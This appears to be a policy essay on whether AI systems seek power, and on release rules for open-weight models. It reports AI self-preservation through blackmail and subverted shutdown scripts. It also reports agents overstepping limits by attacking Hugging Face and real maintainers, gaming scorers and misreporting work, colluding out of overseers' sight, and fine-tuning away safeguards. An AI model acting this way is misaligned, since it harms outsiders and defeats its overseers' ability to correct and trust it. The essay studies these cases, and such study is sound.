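Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as:

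POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward in the present state, and *V*\* is the total reward the best policy can collect from that state on, with later rewards discounted by γ. The average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out a reward the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit. Power in this sense is an agent's ability to do well at whatever goal it turns out to have.

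More options give an agent more power. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that someone has switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single random number. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in either can settle in the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues show that optimal policies tend to keep options open by taking a reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. For example, an agent might end up switched off, in the left room or in the right room, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to assign to these states. There are six ways to assign them, and being off gets the highest reward in only two. In the other four, the optimal policy avoids the off state. If there were 99 rooms, being off would be best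 in only 1 per cent of the shuffles. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. In the video game Pac-Man, which they give as an example, most reward functions favour staying alive even though most look nothing like the game's own score.

Turner and colleagues cite LeCun and Zador's article among works suggesting that people fear power-seeking machines because they imagine them as human. The theorem is a good answer to that suggestion because the tendency it describes comes from the structure of the environment, in which an agent that is off can't reach any other state. The tendency would exist even if humans had never wanted to dominate anyone.

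"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" doesn't settle how trained models behave. Its results cover optimal policies in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex ones. They expect the main conclusions to carry over but haven't proved it. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. The proof also gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, although developers don't choose rewards at random.

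Thorstad illustrates that last point. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those outcomes would reverse his preference, but that doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffles of his values that would lead him to do wrong, without making him any more dangerous. Similarly, a trained system's acceptance of a shutdown isn't necessarily a matter of luck just because most shuffles of its rewards would make it resist.

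Thorstad also tests the method with a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which designers replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most shuffles favour going there. Either this trick is enough to make AI safe, or counting shuffles reveals little about what an intelligent agent would do. Thorstad leans towards the second answer, which seems right.

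He is less convincing when he argues that language models understand morality too well to go badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused for sensible reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes one, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do hours into a difficult task, with a monitoring program in its way and nobody asking about ethics.

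Other philosophers have reached mixed conclusions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes J. Dmitri Gallow's conclusion that "we should not give better than even odds" to an agent making choices that promote its own survival. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that such agents may favour keeping their options open, but argues that disempowering humanity could reduce their options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He adds that an observer often can't rank an agent's choices by power without knowing the agent's goals, so the idea may predict little. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which a coding assistant does not have.

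### What changes when the weights are public

LeCun argued in 2019 that machines would be easier to control than people because "we can physically modify their firmware". A company can modify a closed model running on its own servers, but not the copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

Suppose a developer releases the system in the example with a penalty of 0.10. A user who wants a more persistent assistant removes the penalty, perhaps without understanding its purpose, and blocking the switch again scores 0.98, compared with 0.90 for leaving it alone. Another user keeps the penalty but adds a reward of 0.5 for still being on at the end. Blocking then scores 1.38, and leaving the switch alone scores 1.35. This second user has built in a drive for survival, an exception the no-drive claim allows with the words "unless someone builds it in". Once the weights are public, anyone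 with enough skill can build one in.

In a language model, the practical equivalent of deleting the penalty is fine-tuning, because the model has no single number for the penalty that a user could delete. People have used fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals at little cost. The arithmetic doesn't show whether fine-tuning removes a model's willingness to accept correction as cheaply.

LeCun's habit of repair also suffers, because the users who removed a safeguard on purpose are the least likely to install a corrected version. Bengio asked in the 2019 thread how anyone could guarantee that "no single human will act stupidly", or greedily, and unleash a dangerous AI. He wasn't discussing open weights, but they make his question harder. Take the 99.9 per cent that he thought would satisfy LeCun, and suppose it is the chance that safeguards hold in any one altered version of a model. If people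 make 1,000 versions and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that the safeguards hold in all of them is:

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

So the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. Real versions wouldn't be independent, and a failure in a weak model with few permissions might do no harm. But a level of reliability that sounds reassuring for one company's product is much less reassuring for a model that thousands of strangers are altering.

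### The open-weight answer

Advocates of open weights can reply that wide release also creates many defenders. LeCun proposed in 2019 that some AI systems should act as police for others, and Hugging Face used open models to defend itself in July 2026. LeCun said the defender "will win every time" if it has similar computing power. That condition may often hold, since an escaped copy running on a few rented servers would face companies with whole data centres. But "every time" is too strong, because the defender has to notice the intruder first, and defenders built from the same open model may share its flaws. Bengio thought Russell might also worry that armed defensive machines could have the wrong values too.

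An approach based on repair needs the wide inspection that open weights allow, though this inspection mostly benefits the next version of a model.

The danger of concentrated control is the most persuasive of these arguments, and the no-drive claim strengthens it. If machines never seek power, people who use machines to seek it become the greater worry, and keeping the best models closed puts a few people in a very strong position. Bengio made a related point in 2019 when he said that no person, company or AI should have too much power, because its interests may diverge from everyone else's. If the no-drive claim is false, wide distribution would make it harder for one rogue system to overwhelm all the others, but would also increase the number of systems that might go rogue.

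These arguments support publishing models, but they give a developer no reason to skip testing first. A company could check whether its model resists shutdown, publish the result and then release the weights, and the public would still get the defenders, inspectors and protection from monopoly. The arguments conflict with a release rule only when a bad result would lead a developer or regulator to withhold a model. Someone then has to weigh the benefits of openness against the danger the test found.

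### What follows for release rules

The example and the theorem are both compatible with the no-drive claim. Refuting it would require evidence that AI systems acquire a wish for power or survival without anyone building it in. In his July 2023 testimony, published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell suggested one way this might happen. The human goals that language models absorb from their training text, he thought, might work as "modes" that a conversation can trigger. His example was Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that kept telling a journalist to leave his wife for it. That is a reason to doubt the claim, but one conversation doesn't disprove it.

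It takes much less to show that the claim, even if true, doesn't justify leaving loss of control out. The first step of the five-step argument is that loss of control requires a system that wants power or survival. One coherent case of a system that blocks its off switch without wanting either is enough to refute that step, and the example is such a case. Omohundro needn't be right about almost every powerful system, and the theorem needn't apply to trained models. Thorstad's objections don't rescue the first step either, because he disputes the prediction that AI systems will probably pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Loss of control also covers smaller events, such as an agent that keeps running on a rented server after its operators have tried everything they can to stop it.

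A regulator can't require tests for everything that is merely possible, so the exclusion might still be defensible on other grounds. Models may be too weak to escape human control, as NTIA argued in 2024, or the available tests may measure nothing useful. Openness may also make no difference to the danger, which was the reason Tse and colleagues gave. Thorstad argues that policy on existential risk, such as SB 1047, needs an argument as strong as the interest it has attracted. He would be a better source for advocates of open weights than Andreessen, because he addresses the instrumental argument directly. But a legislator who relied on any of these grounds would have to check them again as models and tests improved, and would have little reason to exempt a model that could already copy itself to new servers and hide from its monitors.

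## What experiments and incidents show about AI systems seeking control

A system that blocks its off switch to finish a task is so far only a worked example. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether real models do anything similar. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI and at a British government institute also took unauthorised action against outsiders on the live internet. What all these systems did is much clearer than why they did it.

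There are three possible explanations when a model interferes with its own shutdown. It may have something like an urge to survive, which would refute the no-drive claim if nobody had built that urge in. It may be removing an obstacle to its task, in which case survival is only a means to finishing the task. Or it may have misread what its users wanted. Researchers can try to tell these apart by changing the circumstances. An urge to survive should persist when the model has no task left to finish, while interference for the sake of a task should stop once the model can finish the task without interfering. If the model misread its users, a clear instruction should stop the interference.

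### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes the study's stress tests, in which models worked as agents in simulated companies. In the best-known test, a model facing shutdown had information about an executive's affair. It threatened to tell his wife and superiors unless the company cancelled the shutdown.

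Anthropic found harmful behaviour across 16 models, including its own and others from OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to TechTalks' *Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study*. The two triggers were a threat to the model's continued operation and a conflict over its goals. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) gives the highest blackmail rate as 96 per cent. Meta was still publishing the weights of its main models in mid-2025, so the 16 almost certainly included an open-weight model, but the highest rate across all 16 doesn't show how the open-weight ones behaved.

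The study shows that a model may refuse harmful requests in conversation and still choose a harmful action that nobody requested. It is poor evidence of how often this would happen in real workplaces, because the researchers had presented the model with a threat and a damaging secret. A model might also treat such a scenario as a story and supply a thriller's ending. That would be only mildly reassuring, because the executive would be harmed either way. A model that resorts to blackmail because machines in fiction do has also picked up something like a human motive from its training text, as Russell suggested to senators.

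Cooper and Velásquez reran two of the scenarios on four closed models in 2026, and the models refused to do harm. The rerun can't show whether developers fixed the problem or the scenarios are now so well known that models recognise them.

### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, ran a simpler experiment in 2025. A model worked through a series of simple problems. Partway through, it was told that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. They ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Their paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports that several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the script to complete the task.

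Palisade also varied how firmly it told the models to accept a shutdown. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, the group's original post, quotes one version that said "please allow yourself to be shut down", another that put "YOU MUST" in capitals, and the strictest, which added that this took priority "over literally any other instruction". Stricter wording mostly reduced resistance but didn't end it. Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

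Google DeepMind's interpretability team then examined the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out during the test. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the model's resistance to shutdown to a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the researchers stated in the prompt that accepting a shutdown took priority.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and Palisade's paper disagree less than their titles suggest, since Palisade's title names incomplete tasks as the cause. Both results can be explained without an urge to survive. The remaining dispute is about whether "ambiguity" is the right word. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggested that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals but doesn't find this a strong enough reason to override an explicit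 order. Another commenter replied that the data support only the claim that a model will avoid a shutdown that would interrupt its current task.

The commenters' point matters for anyone who relies on clear instructions. In the worked example of the off switch, a penalty of 0.10 outweighed the reason to block the switch but left that reason in place. A firm instruction may work the same way. If so, resistance could return when the task matters more or when the model gives the instruction less weight. Palisade found one such weakness in the models it tested, which were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, than when it was in the user's message.

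*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical critique, reports that with a clear instruction in the user's message, resistance to shutdown fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's higher figure of 97 per cent probably reflects an instruction in the system prompt. The critique reasonably argues that most of the results for the other twelve models may count against widespread resistance. But unclear wording doesn't easily explain Grok 4's 72 per cent, and one widely available model is enough to show that an instruction doesn't always work.

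### A warning from ape research

In July 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, criticised this line of work (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). *Lessons from a Chimp* compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers read too many human traits into their animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. Summerfield and colleagues warn that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

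Live Science's headline, which suggested that models might be developing a "survival drive", is a good example of the first mistake. The story of the blackmailed executive is the kind of vivid anecdote the critique refers to. But the critique is about how these studies are interpreted, and however Palisade's trials are interpreted, the shutdown script failed to stop the model. The demand for better theory applies to both sides, because someone who concludes from a model's behaviour that it has no drive for power is also inferring a motive, or the lack of one, from the same thin evidence.

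*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a more careful later study, makes a small open-weight model choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The study counts KEEP as a "self-preservation-like" response but denies that it demonstrates any objective, motive or intention. It also cites a 2023 set of questionnaires in which larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. These results count slightly against the no-drive claim because nobody was trying to teach the models these preferences, but questionnaire answers are weaker evidence than actions.

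### Tests that resemble ordinary work

Two benchmarks from 2026 give agents routine office or server-room jobs, without threats or secrets. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) contains seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, an agent must save a training run before a cost-control system ends it. It can export its work and request an extension, or tamper with the controls. In another, a cloud service is running out of budget, and the agent can ask for more or take credits from another team without approval.

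The researchers ran each task in eight versions, changing one circumstance at a time. They tested ten models three times on every version, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked the final state of the computer, so the score didn't depend on what a model wrote about its reasons. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. That rate slightly overstates disobedience, because two of the eight versions allowed the shortcut.

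Two Gemini models produced 66.3 per cent of the cases. Cases occurred in about 17 per cent of those two models' runs and about 2 per cent of the other eight models' runs. One of the eight belonged to the Kimi family, whose developer publishes its weights. A difference this large between models suggests that the behaviour depends a good deal on how a company trains its model, as LeCun would expect, and isn't simply a consequence of intelligence.

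The most informative result is that the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline in the version where the official procedure could not succeed. Each version had 210 runs, so this one accounts for at least 33 of the 86 cases. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. The agents mostly broke rules when that was the only way to finish, which fits the instrumental argument better than a general appetite for control. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their label describes the type of action, not its cause.

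*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether AI models seek power that their tasks don't require. The researchers made seven frontier models administrators of an isolated computer and gave them sequences of ten maintenance tasks. For example, an agent might set up a user account as requested, then grant itself privileges the task didn't require. In some conditions, the researchers warned the agent that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. AI judges read the logs, and the researchers used human ratings to correct for the judges' errors.

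After that correction, the rate of power-seeking over 2,800 tasks ranged from zero to about 5 per cent, depending on the model. The judges were able to detect power-seeking, since they caught every case when the researchers explicitly told models to seek power. This is probably the best experimental evidence for the no-drive claim. Models with a plausible reason to avoid termination, and the means to entrench themselves, mostly did the maintenance. But Azarm and colleagues found two other failures to be more pronounced: resisting changes to a goal, and gaming the specification, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose, as the boat that circled its lagoon did.

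The two benchmarks' results are largely compatible. Models rarely take extra power when the ordinary route works, and some take it more often when that route is blocked. Even a low rate could matter to a company that runs thousands of agents a day, although the tasks were small and contained, and most of the shortcuts would have done little damage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had far more room to act. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its own account of the July attack alongside independent ones (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices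 for six days.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The instructions ruled out every other route, but the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to break into that way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some of which could run for days.

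OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, and they began searching together for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked. METR concluded that this was a more important motive than stealing answers. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a dishonest solution. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so they could have cheated without attacking anyone.

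METR also had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined the attack. Most agents gave several.

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nothing in the table is an urge for power or survival, and some of the agents' behavior counts against such an urge. Many of the group's projects depended on agents risking their own runs to benefit the others. One agent with a large remaining budget considered an experiment that would end its run, and wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An animal with a survival instinct would not reason so readily about sacrificing itself.

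Yet 66 of the 100 were interested in credentials or infrastructure that the group could use later, and some agents wrote of building up general capabilities for their peers. This is acquiring power in the practical sense, as a means to passing a test. It is less clear why they were so ready to help one another. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether this training was the cause.

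Ambiguous instructions don't explain the attack either. METR found agents writing that the attack was outside the scope of their task and sometimes questioning whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access because it considered this manipulative. Such doubts seldom changed what the agents did. One set its doubts aside, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

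The agents also tried to deceive the scorer. In about 7 per cent of the records that METR examined, an agent had misrepresented what it was doing, always in small trials. Most of the agents' reasoning about concealment concerned automated checks, and very little concerned people. That is consistent with agents that cared about their score and gave little thought to their overseers. But the same techniques could also deceive a person who later reads the record.

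These findings have limits. The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and said they could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not check the labels in the table closely. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what drives its choices. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not question because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that to find causes, outsiders would need to run the models themselves and search the training data, and ideally retrain a model without parts of that data to see what changes.

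Whether this was a loss of control depends on the period considered. For several days the agents acted against OpenAI's intentions and nobody corrected them. Many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July, although OpenAI says that agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems. People could still stop the agents once they knew what was happening. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

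### The British cyber test

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and run it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

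In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

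Most of the nineteen actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so the number of runs is a better guide than the number of actions. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. Those rates are high for models that many companies would like to use, but AISI had created unusual conditions. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do.

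According to AISI, the agent acted "to complete the task it had been set". Nobody told it to deceive anyone. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since this hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. AISI also can't say when, or how fully, the agent understood that its targets were real. An agent is less alarming if it thinks it is attacking characters in an exercise than if it knows it is attacking people, although the maintainer receives the same messages in both cases.

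Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". A genie in a folk tale grants the wish but ignores everything the wisher forgot to mention, so it can cause a disaster without any ambitions of its own. The label fits AISI's case better than LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face attack, which was that the sandboxes leaked. AISI's agents misused access that the institute had deliberately given them rather than breaking out of their sandbox, and any useful agent has to be given some access.

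### Why both sides can cite the same cases

A defender of the no-drive claim can point out that none of this evidence demonstrates that an AI system wanted power for its own sake. The agents at OpenAI pursued a test score, and the agent in AISI's worst case was trying to solve a puzzle. Clear instructions stopped most models from resisting a shutdown, and models with a chance to entrench themselves at work seldom took it. A critic can note that agents in the OpenAI and AISI cases broke into a company, tried to deceive a software maintainer and falsified records to achieve goals that people had given them.

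Both are right about what they set out to show. The evidence is compatible with the no-drive claim but undermines how advocates use it, because behaviour that could lead to a loss of control occurred without any visible urge for power. The evidence doesn't prove that no such urge exists, because researchers have inferred motives from the models' actions and written reasoning, which would not necessarily reveal a tendency that remained unnoticed after training.

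In an experiment, researchers can change one thing and see what difference it makes, but the model may recognise that it is being tested, and the stakes are imaginary. The incidents involved real targets, and the AI systems had more freedom than most experimenters would allow. But without a controlled comparison, it is difficult to tell which of several circumstances affected the systems' behaviour.

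Experiments and incidents both show that trouble is more likely when an agent can't finish its task by permitted means, which makes the finding more credible than either kind of evidence could alone. This condition had the largest effect in the office tasks. At OpenAI, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible targets, and AISI also thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards worse behaviour. The condition is common in real work, which is full of missing permissions and deadlines that nobody can meet.

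### What follows for open models

The models in both incidents were closed. The experiments include open models, but the evidence on them is limited, and none of it shows that publishing a model's weights makes the model itself more inclined to evade control. Tse and colleagues can therefore still say that they see no substantial evidence of a difference due to openness.

The incidents suggest that a difference might come from how a model is set up and monitored. AISI stressed that it had tested the models in a configuration that was not commercially available. Users of an open model choose the safeguards and permissions themselves, so a configuration like AISI's could be an ordinary one. AISI also had security staff who reacted within minutes of an alert, which many people running a downloaded model would not have.

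This becomes a serious marginal risk only once open models are capable enough. A lack of monitoring alone doesn't make an agent dangerous if it can't plan an attack over several days, and the leading open models currently score below the best closed ones. The argument for release rules here concerns what to check as that gap changes.

An open model would also have helped the investigators, because METR could not run the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Anyone can rerun an open model under the same conditions as often as they like. The Qwen study tests whether adjusting a model's internal activity can make it accept shutdown without affecting its other answers, which requires access to the model's weights. Someone else could presumably use the same access to make the model resist shutdown.

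*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses another advantage of openness, access to copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. It uses these checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model, to examine whether unrequested goals such as self-preservation emerge. The training method rewards a model for answers that software can verify, much as ExploitGym's scorer did. In one scenario, a model organising a climate conference notices that influential sceptics plan to attend. Another model then scores its reply between 0 and 1 for signs that it is pursuing goals nobody gave it. A written reply is weaker evidence than an action, but comparing checkpoints could help establish whether training produces the tendency, which no one could learn from the finished model alone.

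If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, testing it with the company's own filters in place reveals little about how it will behave when others run it. A test in which every task is solvable also leaves out the condition that caused the most trouble. In 2024 Meta's Rob Sherman complained, reasonably at the time, that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests California wanted. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues have since published their benchmark code, including the version in which the honest route is blocked.
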